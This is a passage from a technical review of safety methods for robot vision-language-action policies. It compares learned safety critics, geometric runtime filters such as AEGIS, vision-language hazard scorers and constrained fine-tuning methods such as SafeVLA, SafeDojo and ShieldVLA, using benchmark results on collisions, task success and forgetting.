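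When the filter controlled the robot, a median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on the short tasks and 34% on the long ones. Part of this loss occurs because the filter treats the limit as already broken, and can't flag a new violation, if the erroneous copy already places an object more than 5 mm from its starting point.

Real perception systems make many small errors and a few very large ones. Bolla trained a network to read object positions from images, and its median error for objects outside the task was 0.56 mm. In the worst tenth of cases, the error was 3.4 mm or more, and errors were larger still for the objects the robot had to handle. The filter that used this network kept 6.5 percentage points less of the safety gain than one with evenly spread errors of about the same median size. Good average accuracy is not enough, then, for a critic that has to choose between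 similar movements.

### A veto with a fallback

If a critic can detect danger but can't rank actions, the sensible design is to veto the policy's action and make a fixed safe movement, without choosing among the policy's proposals. Bolla's own comparison supports this. The scripted lifts accounted for most of the gain on both the long and short tasks. On the short tasks, lifts without ranking came within 0.8 points of the full filter's safety rate, while ranking without lifts fell 5.8 points short.

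Even with a perfect ranking, there would often be no safe candidate to choose. On the short tasks, all 64 sampled candidates were unsafe at 43% of the decisions where the first proposal was unsafe.

Bolla's test used the exact simulator, not a learned critic, to determine when a lift was needed. The lift was executed only if the simulator predicted fewer violations than for the policy's proposed action. A critic that recognises only dangerous states could trigger the lift but couldn't make that comparison.

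Suppose a smaller critic has an AUROC of 0.864, its scores for safe and unsafe decisions follow bell curves of equal width, and the designer accepts false alarms on 5% of safe decisions. As a rough estimate, the critic would catch about 46% of unsafe decisions. If 4% of decisions are unsafe, then in every 1,000 decisions it would catch about 18 of the 40 unsafe ones and interrupt 48 safe ones. The policy makes a new decision every quarter of a second, so a ten-second task would include about two unnecessary lifts. Such a critic would prevent some accidents but fall far short of the exact filter.

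The exact filter can't exist outside simulation, and it didn't work in every simulator, because Bolla couldn't restore the state exactly on two other benchmarks, ManiSkill3 and SimplerEnv. Physical properties matter as well as positions. On the long tasks, a 10% error in the simulated friction hurt the selection of safe actions more than a 9 mm position error.

### Why SafeDojo's scores look so much better

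The figures for SafeDojo's safety head and Bolla's critics measure different things, so the safety head's seemingly higher score, an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97, doesn't show that it outperforms any of them.

SafeDojo's figures are pooled, so they can't show whether the head separates good from bad actions in the same situation. The SafeDojo experiments also lack a control that receives the scene without the action, the kind of control that exposed the problem in Bolla's critics. SafeDojo's head predicts only contact, while Bolla's critics predict whether the robot will break any of several limits, including those on force and small displacements.

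Contact is also easier to predict once it has started. On one SafeDojo task, the starting policy avoided the obstacle in 42% of episodes but averaged 36 steps in contact across all episodes, which is about 62 steps, or roughly three seconds, per colliding episode. If the training recordings look similar, many of the positive examples show an arm already pressing against the obstacle, and recognising those doesn't require predicting a collision.

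The head may still be adequate for its use in SafeDojo, which compares whole imagined trajectories during training. These trajectories end up in different states, so a good detector of dangerous states may be enough. But the figures don't support using the head to choose between 16 similar chunks at run time.

### Vision-language models as hazard scorers

Engineers could avoid training a critic from scratch by asking a general vision-language model how dangerous an image looks. Tayal and Nambi do this to produce training labels. Their scorer rates each camera frame on separate questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards it and how much room is left to manoeuvre. A weighted sum of the answers becomes the frame's safety score, after a calibration step that uses only whether the episode was safe overall.

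One paper reports that scorers with fewer than 8 billion parameters collapse on rare frames. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL gave the same answer to every question about a given frame, and its AUROC on frames close to contact was 0.500, which is chance level. The 8-billion-parameter version answered the questions separately but reached only 0.512 with the original five. Adding two questions proposed by a 72-billion-parameter model raised the AUROC to 0.608 for the 8-billion-parameter version and 0.550 for the smaller one.

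The 8-billion threshold is tentative, because Tayal and Nambi tested only these two sizes from one model family, on 160 selected robot positions. One particular failure disappeared at that size, but a scorer at 0.608 is still a weak judge.

More surprisingly, policies trained with labels from the weaker, small scorer did almost as well. They succeeded without a violation in 56% of episodes at an average cost of 7.59, compared with 54% and 6.90 for the larger scorer. The larger scorer had a clearer advantage when the colours or lighting changed. A critic trained on many noisy labels may average out some of the errors, or much of the benefit may not depend on the scorer recognising hazards.

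Three 2026 papers by the same two researchers examine whether a smaller critic can judge the scene, and their conclusions changed from paper to paper. All three use CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, June 2026) reported that CLIP's match scores for captions about danger rose several steps before a simulated racing car hit a barrier. It also reported that training with this signal cut catastrophic episodes from 41% to 26% in a driving simulator at medium difficulty.

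By September they had found otherwise, reporting in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* that no CLIP signal rose before collisions. With the CLIP signal, catastrophic episodes fell from 31.6% to 19.4% on the hardest driving setting, but they did not fall on the medium one and rose from 14.0% to 32.7% on the easy one. Part of the improvement on the hardest setting may come from cars that barely moved, since 28.6% of episodes with the CLIP signal had no safety cost and almost no progress, compared with 5.2% without it.

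In October, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, asked what the score responds to. They applied it to recordings of policies that had never received it, so the score couldn't influence the driving. It compares each image with four captions about safe driving and four about danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". Across 130 collisions, the score did drop, starting about 20 steps before contact. That looks like a warning, but several checks pointed to another cause:

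- The drop was larger when the nearest hazard was far away (1.37 standard deviations) than when it was near (0.34, which could be noise).
- The two captions that mentioned a collision but not the track showed no clear response.
- Rewriting the safe captions as negations left the drop in their match almost unchanged, at 0.51 standard deviations instead of 0.53.
- Captions about unrelated scenes reversed the effect.

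All eight captions describe a car on the road, and most of them place it on a racetrack. A car that is about to crash has often already drifted out of line, so the image no longer resembles that typical scene. CLIP apparently responds to this mismatch, whether or not a barrier is in view. The effect appeared only from the driver's viewpoint in the racing simulator, and only from overhead in one of the other simulated environments.

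Tetteh and Fleming then trained new driving policies with the score's confidence value fixed at a constant. The rate of catastrophic episodes was 17.6%, compared with 19.2% with the real values and 28.1% without any vision-language signal. The difference between the first two rates could easily be chance, but the constant was evidently no worse than the real values. A safer policy therefore doesn't prove that the scorer recognised any hazards.

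These experiments cover simulated driving and simple navigation, mostly with a small CLIP model, so they don't show that every vision-language model fails to detect hazards. A larger CLIP model's scores indicated more danger before contact, but the researchers didn't check whether the model was responding to the hazard itself. The findings also apply less directly to SafeLoop, which keeps its vision-language model frozen but trains a head on labelled hazards. The experiments show that a score's name and captions aren't evidence of what it measures.

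### Borrowing the policy's own perception

The opposite approach is to use what the policy has already computed. A filter has to identify the object the robot is supposed to touch, because treating every object as an obstacle would stop the robot from picking anything up. A separate vision-language model can do this, but it is usually too slow to run at every step. *Your Model Already Knows* instead extracts the identity of that object from inside π0.5.

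To choose an attention head, the researchers ran the policy for four episodes and recorded the attention of all its heads. For each head, they measured how much attention fell on the object that mattered at that moment, first the bowl to be grasped and then the plate. Only a few heads tracked the object well, and they chose the best one.

At run time, a small object detector outlines everything in the image. The filter adds up the attention on each object over recent frames and divides by the object's area. Suppose the bowl covers 2% of the image and receives 30% of the attention, while a cabinet covers 40% and receives 40%. The bowl's density is 15 and the cabinet's is 1, so the filter treats the bowl as the target, even though the cabinet received more attention in total. The control barrier function then keeps the hand away from everything except the bowl. If no object's density is clearly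 the highest, the filter treats all of them as obstacles.

Reading the attention takes less than a millisecond. The full filter takes about 49 milliseconds per step, which just fits the 50 available at 20 Hz. The table shows safe success rates averaged over the four SafeLIBERO task groups.

| Obstacle | π0.5 alone | True starting position, never updated | Attention-guided filter |
|---|---|---|---|
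| Still, near the target | 11.5% | 63.1% | 59.9% |
| Still, in the path | 20.0% | 55.6% | 53.8% |
| Moving | 21.4% | 25.5% | 55.8% |

With still obstacles, the borrowed attention signal worked almost as well as perfect knowledge of the obstacle, without any training of the policy or the head. With moving obstacles, it worked far better than the fixed position, mainly because it followed them. But it did worse on long tasks with an obstacle in the path, which the averages obscure. On those tasks, the attention-guided filter had a safe success rate of 24.0%, against 42.5% for the fixed position, and collided in 39.5% of episodes, against 14.0%. The researchers had selected the attention head using four short tasks. Long tasks involve two objects in sequence, so the head may fail to follow the current one.

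### Shared blind spots

A filter that uses the policy's perception also inherits its mistakes. Suppose the instruction is to pick up the bowl, but the policy mistakes the glass for the bowl and reaches for it. The attention head presumably marks the glass as the target, and the filter removes it from the list of obstacles. The safeguard for unclear cases doesn't help, because the policy is confidently wrong, so nothing stops the hand from hitting the glass.

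The attention data suggest that this problem occurs in practice. The researchers recorded attention in 80 episodes of long tasks, 44 of which succeeded. In the early part of each episode, the density of attention on the correct object separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.89. The researchers see this as a useful confidence signal, and it could trigger an alarm. But it means that the filter's information about the target is worst in the episodes where the policy is failing.

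Shared errors can greatly increase how often the policy and critic are both wrong. If each misreads 5% of scenes and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of scenes. If they always misread the same scenes, both are wrong in 5%. The critic's accuracy, measured alone, is the same in either case.

Reused features can also omit the hazard, as the planner's features omitted the block in Mootz and colleagues' maze. Failure detectors such as SAFE could have the same problem because they read a policy's internal features. In Bolla's results, policy features didn't solve the ranking problem either, since no critic exceeded a within-decision AUROC of 0.560 with any input.

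The attention-guided filter shares only part of its perception with the policy. Its object detector and depth measurements are separate, so a policy error can make it mistake a glass for the target but can't make it misjudge where the glass is. Designers could reduce this risk by having a slower, independent model check the target's identity now and then, while the attention head tracks the target in between. The two models could still make the same errors, because many vision models learn from similar collections of internet images and may struggle with the same things, such as transparent glass. To find out whether they do, designers would need to test the critic on scenes that the policy is known to misread.

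## Task skill and safety on the same base policy

A fair comparison between an external filter and constrained fine-tuning must start from the same policy. *SafeDojo* comes closest to this, testing AEGIS, SafeVLA's training method and its own method on one 7-billion-parameter version of OpenVLA-OFT.

Every method started from the same policy, which had been fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations from SafeLIBERO. AEGIS corrected this policy's actions at run time without changing its weights. The other methods trained the weights further, with equal numbers of policy updates. All training used Level I of the benchmark, where the obstacle is near the target object. No method trained on Level II, where the obstacle is in the path of the movement.

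The table shows averages over 16 tasks, apparently with 50 episodes per task and level. PPO and WMPO are reinforcement learning methods that use only task reward. WMPO trains the policy in a learned video model, as SafeDojo does. The collision-free figures average the paper's per-task rates.

| Method | Level I: success / safe success / collision-free | Level II: success / safe success / collision-free |
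|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 52.1% / 39.0% / 63.9% | 52.1% / 43.4% / 70.6% |
| AEGIS filter | 32.4% / 28.5% / 81.5% | 33.1% / 30.5% / 88.5% |
| PPO (reward only) | 54.1% / 39.9% / 61.4% | 52.1% / 43.3% / 70.4% |
| WMPO (reward only) | 60.6% / 44.9% / 64.4% | 55.8% / 46.1% / 68.3% |
| SafeVLA's training | 54.3% / 45.0% / 71.3% | 56.5% / 49.5% / 75.9% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% / 53.3% / 72.8% | 57.0% / 49.6% / 73.8% |

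With the filter, the robot had the fewest collisions but also finished the fewest tasks. On Level I, the filter cut the share of episodes with a collision from 36% to 19%, while SafeDojo's training cut it to 27%. However, in 53% of the filtered episodes, the robot touched no obstacle but still didn't finish the task, compared with 25% of episodes with the base policy alone and 20% with SafeDojo.

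WMPO, which never receives a safety cost, raised safe success on Level I by 6 points because it completed more tasks. SafeVLA's training raised it by the same amount. SafeDojo raised it by 14 points, so better task skill, rather than safety training, could account for about 40% of its gain.

SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA also depends on familiar obstacle layouts. On Level II, SafeDojo's gain in safe success over the base policy shrank from 14 points to about 6, while SafeVLA's stayed at about 6. The two methods differed by one safe success in 800 episodes, and SafeVLA's policy collided slightly less often.

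### Where the filter helped and where it got in the way

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The entries below cover five of the 16 Level I tasks, and each gives task success followed by the share of collision-free episodes.

| Task | Base policy | AEGIS | SafeDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto the cabinet | 82% / 64% | 82% / 100% | 82% / 80% |
| Soup and cream cheese into the basket | 60% / 38% | 48% / 88% | 60% / 36% |
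| Two mugs onto two plates | 62% / 90% | 4% / 98% | 64% / 90% |
| Mug onto a plate, pudding beside it | 38% / 86% | 0% / 100% | 34% / 86% |
| Orange juice into the basket | 30% / 64% | 2% / 40% | 60% / 72% |

On the cabinet task, the filter removed every collision and left task success unchanged, so safe success rose from 62% to 82%, above SafeDojo's 78%. The filter also had the highest safe success on the soup and cheese task, at 40%, compared with 24% for both the base policy and SafeDojo.

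On the mug task, by contrast, the filter reduced successes from 31 to 2, although the base policy had collided in only 5 of 50 episodes. The filter must have interfered in many episodes that were not heading for a collision, or slowed the arm so much that it ran out of time. On the orange juice task, the filter increased collisions from 36% of episodes to 60%. It may have guarded the wrong object, or kept the hand clear while another part of the arm hit something, but *SafeDojo* doesn't analyse these cases.

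AEGIS had a higher collision-free rate than SafeDojo on 12 of the 16 tasks at Level I and 14 at Level II. But its safe success was higher on only three tasks at Level I.

### Why AEGIS did better in its own tests

Hu and colleagues reported that AEGIS raised task success on π0.5 from 57.8% to 67.5%, but in the SafeDojo test it lowered success by 20 points. Several differences between the experiments could explain the opposite results.

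The most important factor is probably how often the base policy collides. In Agarwal's run, π0.5 collided and failed in about 39% of episodes and completed the task without a collision in only 15%, so a filter had many failures to prevent and few clean successes to disrupt. SafeDojo's base policy, which had already trained on collision-free demonstrations, collided and failed in 23% of Level I episodes and succeeded without a collision in 39%. A filter there had more clean successes to disrupt than collision failures to prevent. Interventions harm strong policies in Landeg and Tambe's formula for the same reason.

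The policies may also differ in how well they recover from a detour. Many episodes in the SafeDojo test avoided collisions but did not finish the task, which looks like the failure to return to the goal that Hu and colleagues saw with π0.5. A policy fine-tuned on one narrow set of demonstrations might handle unfamiliar positions even worse than π0.5, although neither experiment tested this.

A third difference may be the time limit. On the two long Level I tasks that AEGIS never completed, its episodes averaged exactly 500 steps. SafeVLA's episodes on one of those tasks averaged 584 steps, so AEGIS seems to have had a shorter limit. Hu and colleagues allowed 550 steps. This probably put AEGIS at a disadvantage on the long tasks, but it can't explain the whole gap. Without the long tasks, the filter still lowered average success on Level I from 54.5% to 38.8%, and safe success from 40.7% to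 34.3%.

Finally, the *SafeDojo* paper doesn't describe how the researchers set up AEGIS's obstacle detection or whether they adjusted the filter to the new policy.

Most other groups that test geometric filters on SafeLIBERO use π0.5 as the base. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) compares its method with AEGIS on that policy, using obstacle positions from the simulator to exclude perception errors. π0.5 with the idealised filter in *Your Model Already Knows* reached 63.1% safe success with still obstacles near the target, compared with 53.3% for SafeDojo on the same kind of layout. The two results come from different policies and test code, so they don't rank the methods, but they suggest that the choice of base policy matters at least as much as the choice between filtering and retraining.

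### The real-robot trials

SafeDojo also tested every method on real Franka arms. The five tasks, such as putting bread into a toaster or stacking blocks, each had 10 trials and a box placed in the arm's path.

| Method | Successes in 50 trials | Safe successes in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 10 | 5 |
| AEGIS filter | 9 | 8 |
| WoVR (reward only, learned video model) | 33 | 11 |
| SafeVLA's training | 20 | 18 |
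| SafeDojo | 38 | 35 |

The base policy failed all 20 trials of the two stacking tasks, and so did the filtered version. A filter can't supply a skill the policy lacks. On the other three tasks, AEGIS had eight safe successes and the base policy had five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA is too large to be luck in 50 trials. WoVR finished almost as many tasks as SafeDojo but hit the box in two thirds of its successes. On the real arm, reward-only training therefore improved skill without much improvement in safety. However, the trials come from one laboratory, and the researchers advise caution because there were so few.

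### VisionCBF against SafeVLA

While testing their own training method, Tayal and Nambi also scored SafeVLA and VisionCBF. VisionCBF is an earlier method by Tayal and other colleagues that uses a control barrier function with camera images. The success rate counts only episodes that reached the goal without any violation. Cost is the average total per episode, and each figure comes from 200 episodes.

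| Environment | Fine-tuned without safety: success / cost | SafeVLA: success / cost | VisionCBF: success / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car among obstacles | 8% / 45.7 | 22% / 2.66 | 18% / 1.31 |
| Small wheeled robot | 30% / 22.2 | 34% / 14.6 | 38% / 12.1 |
| Household navigation | 45% / 13.2 | 59% / 1.82 | 24% / 1.22 |
| Household fetching | 15% / 14.1 | 34% / 8.98 | 18% / 6.34 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 10% / 45.0 | 34% / 13.4 | 29% / 6.8 |

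VisionCBF had a lower cost than SafeVLA in all five environments and a lower success rate in four. The success rates differed clearly only in the two household environments, by 35 and 16 percentage points. The differences of 4 or 5 points in the other three could be due to chance with 200 episodes. In household navigation, VisionCBF also had a lower success rate than the policy without safety training, because a robot that rarely causes a violation can still fail to reach its destination.

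This looks like the AEGIS result, but it is unclear whether VisionCBF ran as a filter on a frozen policy. When discussing earlier work, Tayal and Nambi describe such methods as runtime filters on a fixed pretrained policy. However, they don't list VisionCBF among their experimental baselines, and they call SafeVLA the only published baseline in their limitations section. They also don't say which policy VisionCBF was attached to or how often it changed an action. The title of the work they cite for it refers to synthesising a safe policy with barrier certificates, so VisionCBF could train its own policy. The table is therefore weak evidence about external filters.

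### What the contest left out

Both comparisons come from researchers proposing a new training method, who had more reason to tune their own method than the alternatives. For example, the SafeDojo paper compares several starting values for its Lagrange multiplier on one Level I task that is also part of the final test, and uses the best one. Leaving that task out changes the average safe success of SafeDojo and SafeVLA by less than half a point each, so this choice alone doesn't explain the lead. The paper reports no comparable search for AEGIS.

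Every safety method also has a setting that trades safety against task success. In a geometric filter it is the size of the ellipsoids or the factor that limits how fast the distance to an obstacle may shrink, and in SafeVLA it is the cost budget. Suppose one filter setting gives 80% collision-free episodes and 30% success, and a looser one gives 72% and 50%. The first looks far worse than SafeDojo, and the second only somewhat worse. Both comparisons test each method at a single setting, so they can't show how much a better setting would narrow the difference. In Mootz and colleagues' maze, the threshold alone determined whether a filter refused few safe actions or most of them.

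The comparison also included no learned critic with a recovery method. AEGIS and VisionCBF both rely on barrier functions, and AEGIS makes only the smallest correction to the policy's action, with no plan for getting the arm back on course. The best evidence for a learned critic with recovery comes from *SafeLoop*, whose rollbacks cut body hazards on OpenVLA-OFT by three quarters without lowering task success.

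That result shows that an external layer doesn't have to reduce task success, even on a policy closely related to SafeDojo's. But SafeLoop's 24 tasks had no obstacles added to provoke collisions, and the test included no constrained fine-tuning method. Rollback may work less well when the arm has to get around a box on every attempt.

### Skill in the weights and skill in use

"Preserved skill" can mean what the policy's weights still allow it to do, or what the robot does with the safety measures switched on. Freezing the weights guarantees only the first. In the mug task, the frozen policy placed both mugs in 62% of episodes without the filter, but in only 4% with it. An operator can restore the skill at once by switching the filter off, but the collisions also return.

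A filter may also interfere in scenes that aren't dangerous. AEGIS's vision-language model has to name an obstacle, so the filter may treat some object as one even on a nearly empty table. Hu and colleagues note that the filter passes an action unchanged when it detects no risk, but every SafeLIBERO scene contains an added obstacle, so the results can't confirm this for ordinary scenes.

The success rates for SafeDojo, reward-only WMPO and WoVR don't measure whether retraining damaged the policy's ability to do tasks that the training didn't cover. SafeDojo's 64.5% averages 16 specialist copies of the policy, each scored only on its own training task. Reward-only WMPO also uses one copy per task, and WoVR uses one for each group of four tasks.

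### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Machine learning researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. Supervised training on a narrow set of demonstrations can easily cause it. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a policy learned new tasks to a 93% success rate, but its success on ten earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, with six of the ten falling to zero. *RECALL* (2026) shows a similar collapse after training only on newly collected recovery data, and prevents it by mixing in the old data.

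SafeDojo's base policy went through supervised fine-tuning on collision-free demonstrations before the comparison. If that stage caused forgetting, it affected AEGIS too, because the policy AEGIS kept frozen had already been fine-tuned.

Reinforcement learning seems to forget much less. The most relevant measurement comes from Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, who trained OpenVLA-OFT on a series of LIBERO tasks, one after another, with task reward only. They used GRPO, the algorithm behind SafeDojo, together with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights $W_0$ fixed and trains a small correction:

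$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a correction of rank 32, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

After training on all the tasks, the policy had lost less than 2 percentage points on average on earlier tasks, and in one benchmark it had improved on them. It also did slightly better on held-out tasks. This held for a sequence of 30 tasks, and for π0 and the original OpenVLA on other benchmarks.

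Hu, Shim and colleagues then changed one component at a time on the tasks that vary object positions. Before training, the policy succeeded in about 57% of episodes on the training tasks and 52% on the held-out ones. The small network started with similar success rates.

| Training | Success on trained tasks | Average loss on earlier tasks | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large policy, GRPO, LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3 points | 57.1% |
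| Supervised learning instead of GRPO | 29.9% | 78.7 points | 1.1% |
| Small policy (12 million parameters) | 13.1% | 11.4 points | 0.0% |
| GRPO without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 points | 0.0% |

All three ingredients were necessary. Their explanation for the effect of reinforcement learning starts from its update rule:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

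The average runs over actions that the policy chooses. If the policy gives a movement a probability of 0.001, that movement appears about once in 1,000 samples, so training on these samples can only slowly make it common. Supervised learning raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator did, however unlikely it was under the policy, and lowers the probability of existing behaviour.

LoRA seems to limit forgetting by preventing a few layers from changing drastically. A LoRA correction of rank 512 caused almost no forgetting (0.6 points), although its changes were on average about as complex as those of full fine-tuning. The complexity of the changes varied about five times as much from layer to layer in full fine-tuning as it did with LoRA.

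Other studies partly agree. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that models forget less after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Most of its evidence comes from language models, but it also includes a simulated robot trained on one drawer task and tested on others. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes forgetting as a central failure of reinforcement fine-tuning, especially when the training signal is narrow compared with what the pretrained model can do. It also finds that LoRA reduces forgetting. *RL Forgets!* (2026) reports catastrophic forgetting in vision-language models even with reinforcement learning, and a penalty for drifting from the starting policy didn't prevent it.

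*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) adds that a robot policy's internal representations can still contain the knowledge for a task after the policy's performance on that task has dropped. A retrained policy can therefore keep a skill it no longer shows, as a filtered policy can.

None of these studies trained with a safety cost, so it is unclear whether their results hold for safety training. A cost changes only the advantage $A$ in the update rule, so the argument about sampled actions should still apply. But a policy penalized for every contact with an obstacle might learn to avoid contact in general, even when it has to push a drawer shut or press a plate into a dish rack. Detecting this would require tests on other tasks.

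It is also unclear whether the constrained methods meet the conditions that prevented forgetting. *SafeDojo* doesn't mention LoRA in its description of policy training and switches off the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, though the small number of updates does limit the drift. SafeVLA's original policy has only about 20 million trainable parameters, so it is closer in size to the small network that forgot everything than to OpenVLA-OFT.

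The SafeDojo results contain a small hint that a specialist policy may forget little and carry some safer behaviour over to a new task. In one group of tasks, the fourth task is to open a drawer and put a bowl inside at Level I, and to put cream cheese into a bowl at Level II. If the researchers used the drawer specialist for the cream cheese task, they tested it outside its training. Success on the cream cheese task was 62%, compared with 66% for the base policy, and safe success was 44%, compared with 32%. However, this is a single task with 50 episodes, and the paper doesn't say which copy of the policy was used.

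## Using a critic in training, and using both together

A developer can also combine the two approaches. Tayal and Nambi built ShieldVLA, which uses a safety critic to steer fine-tuning and then discards the critic. Nguyen and colleagues added a runtime check to policies already trained for safety with SafeVLA.

### A critic for the worst moment

SafeVLA adds up the violations in an episode. ShieldVLA's critic instead estimates the lowest safety margin the robot will reach. The margin $\ell$ is positive when the scene is safe, negative during a violation, and larger the further away the danger is.

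Suppose an arm scrapes along a table edge for 20 steps with a margin of −0.01, and on another attempt hits a glass once with a margin of −0.2. The summed violation is 0.2 both times, but the worst margin is 20 times as far below zero for the glass. However, the worst margin doesn't account for repeated violations, so hitting the glass ten times gives the same value as hitting it once.

The critic learns from this equation:

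$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(s),\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]\Big\}$$

- $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the score of the best action in the next state $s'$. The critic therefore assumes that the robot does its best from then on, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the states that might come next.
- The minimum keeps whichever is lower, the present margin or the best achievable future one. In a sum, good steps can make up for a bad one, but here they can't.
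- The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives most of the weight to that minimum and a little to the present margin alone.

In an example with a discount of 0.99, an arm is moving towards a glass. Its margin is 0.3 now, 0.1 at the next step, when it can no longer stop, and −0.2 at contact. Contact scores −0.2. One step earlier the score is $0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times (-0.2) = -0.197$, and two steps earlier it is $0.01 \times 0.3 + 0.99 \times (-0.197) = -0.192$. Continuing therefore scores almost as badly as the collision, even though the current margin is 0.3. If turning now would keep the margin at 0.1 or above, the turn scores at least about 0.10, and the current state still counts as safe because a safe action is available.

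Fisac and colleagues introduced this discounted form in 2019. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that without the discount, the equation doesn't give a network a stable target to learn from. It interprets $\gamma$ as the chance that the episode continues, so with probability $1-\gamma$ the episode ends and only the present margin counts.

The discount also distorts the score. Tayal and Nambi use the sign of the score to tell whether a safe continuation exists, but this is exact only without the discount. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) raises the more general problem that discounting can change what the value means. Suppose the margin stays at 0.3 until an unavoidable collision at −0.2. With the discount of 0.95 that ShieldVLA uses for a small wheeled robot, the score is positive whenever the collision is at least ten steps (one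 second) away. ShieldVLA partly makes up for this by requiring a score above a threshold, which is 0.1 for that robot and extends the warning to 17 steps before the collision.

The training formula also has a probable misprint. As printed, it multiplies the margin of a collision that ends the episode by $1-\gamma$, so −0.2 becomes −0.002, but according to the text, final states keep their full margin. If the code follows the formula, the critic gets a very weak signal on the arm task, where contact ends the episode.

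### The gate

During fine-tuning, ShieldVLA scores the policy's average action $\bar a$ for each image $o$ and uses the result as a switch:

$$\mathcal{L} = \zeta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \beta\,(1-\zeta)\,\big(-Q(o,\bar a)\big)$$

The switch $\zeta$ is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, so each state contributes either the reward term or the safety term. The safety term follows the critic's gradient to change the action in the direction that raises the score. For example, if moving the hand slightly to the left would raise the score, the update shifts the policy's action to the left. ShieldVLA therefore needs no separate recovery policy.

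The weight $\beta$ works much like a Lagrange multiplier, and ShieldVLA uses SafeVLA's budgets on the household tasks. But $\beta$ acts only in flagged states and never falls below 0.5, so a policy well under budget still learns to move away from danger. SafeVLA's multiplier, by contrast, weakens the reward signal in every state, including when the robot is in an empty corridor.

The critic trains alongside the policy and can reuse up to 500,000 stored steps, including rare violations that PPO would discard after each update. For the arm policy, Tayal and Nambi train two critics and use the lower estimate, because overestimating safety is most harmful there.

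If the critic wrongly flags contact that the task requires, the hard switch removes the reward signal when it is needed, and training pushes the policy away from the contact. The experiments provide little evidence about this, because only one of the five test environments, household fetching, requires the robot to touch anything.

### Results in five environments

Tayal and Nambi gave each method the same pretrained policy, the same amount of practice and the same number of updates. An episode again counts as a success only if it has no violation.

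| Environment | SafeVLA: success / cost | ShieldVLA: success / cost | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car among obstacles | 22% / 2.66 | 32% / 1.30 | 51% |
| Small wheeled robot | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.90 | 53% |
| Household navigation | 59% / 1.82 | 68% / 1.44 | 21% |
| Household fetching | 34% / 8.98 | 49% / 5.50 | 39% |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.50 | 74% |

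The headline claims are a success rate 13 points higher than SafeVLA's and a cost 57% lower, averaged over the five environments. The success figure matches the table, but the average cost reduction is about 47%. The 57% figure counts the simulated car as a 100% reduction. The text gives the car's cost as zero, but it is 1.30 in both the main results and a repeat with three training runs. In a separate test on the car, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.15 cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.08 with almost no loss of success, so a cost near zero at the default of 0.2 is plausible. The 47% figure is still safer to use.

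ShieldVLA beat SafeVLA on both measures in all five environments, but its policies are still far from safe. The fetching robot averages 5.5 violations per episode. The wheeled robot's cost is more than twice its training budget of 3.0, though test episodes could last 400 steps, compared with 100 in training. All five environments are simulated, and Tayal and Nambi claim no formal guarantee.

### Which part did the work

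To test the gate, Tayal and Nambi kept the trained critic and replaced the switch with a Lagrangian penalty, but only on the wheeled robot. The penalty version had a 33% success rate and a cost of 7.80, compared with 54% and 6.90 for the gate.

The ShieldVLA paper credits the gate for the method's advantage, but the critic probably accounts for most of the improvement in safety, and the gate for most of the improvement in success. On the same robot, SafeVLA had 34% success at a safety cost of 14.6. Using the critic as a penalty nearly halved that cost without changing success. Adding the gate then raised success by 21 points and reduced the cost slightly further.

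Like the gate, the penalty has no effect in safe states, because it is zero whenever the critic's score is positive. The main difference is that the penalty version keeps the task reward in dangerous states and the gate removes it. Removing the reward helped the robot finish more tasks, which is a little surprising. This is probably because the environment always places the obstacle on the line between the robot and its goal, so the reward for getting closer to the goal also draws the robot toward the obstacle. The gate may help less where reward and safety conflict less often.

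Another test replaced the graded margin, which comes from a vision-language model's ratings, with a simple collision signal. Safety cost fell on the wheeled robot and the arm, but success also fell, from 54% to 31% on the wheeled robot and from 45% to 25% on the arm. On household fetching, success rose from 49% to 60%, but safety cost rose too. According to the text, the simple signal ruined success in three of four environments, but the table shows this in only two.

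ShieldVLA's cost also rose less than SafeVLA's when colours and lighting changed. With both changed, its cost on the wheeled robot rose from 6.9 to 10.7, while SafeVLA's rose from 14.6 to 22.7. Tayal and Nambi attribute this to the critic's scores dropping in unfamiliar scenes, which makes the gate trigger earlier and steer the policy into recovery. But the deployed robot runs neither the critic nor the gate, so this can't happen at run time. Its caution must come from what the policy learned in training.

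### Adding a check to a safety-trained policy

The argument for using both is that training makes unsafe proposals rarer, and the filter catches those that remain. Training should also reduce vetoes, but it mostly removes the justified ones. For the example critic described earlier, which wrongly flags 5% of safe decisions, cutting unsafe decisions from 2% to 0.2% lowers vetoes only from 67 to 52 per 1,000 decisions.

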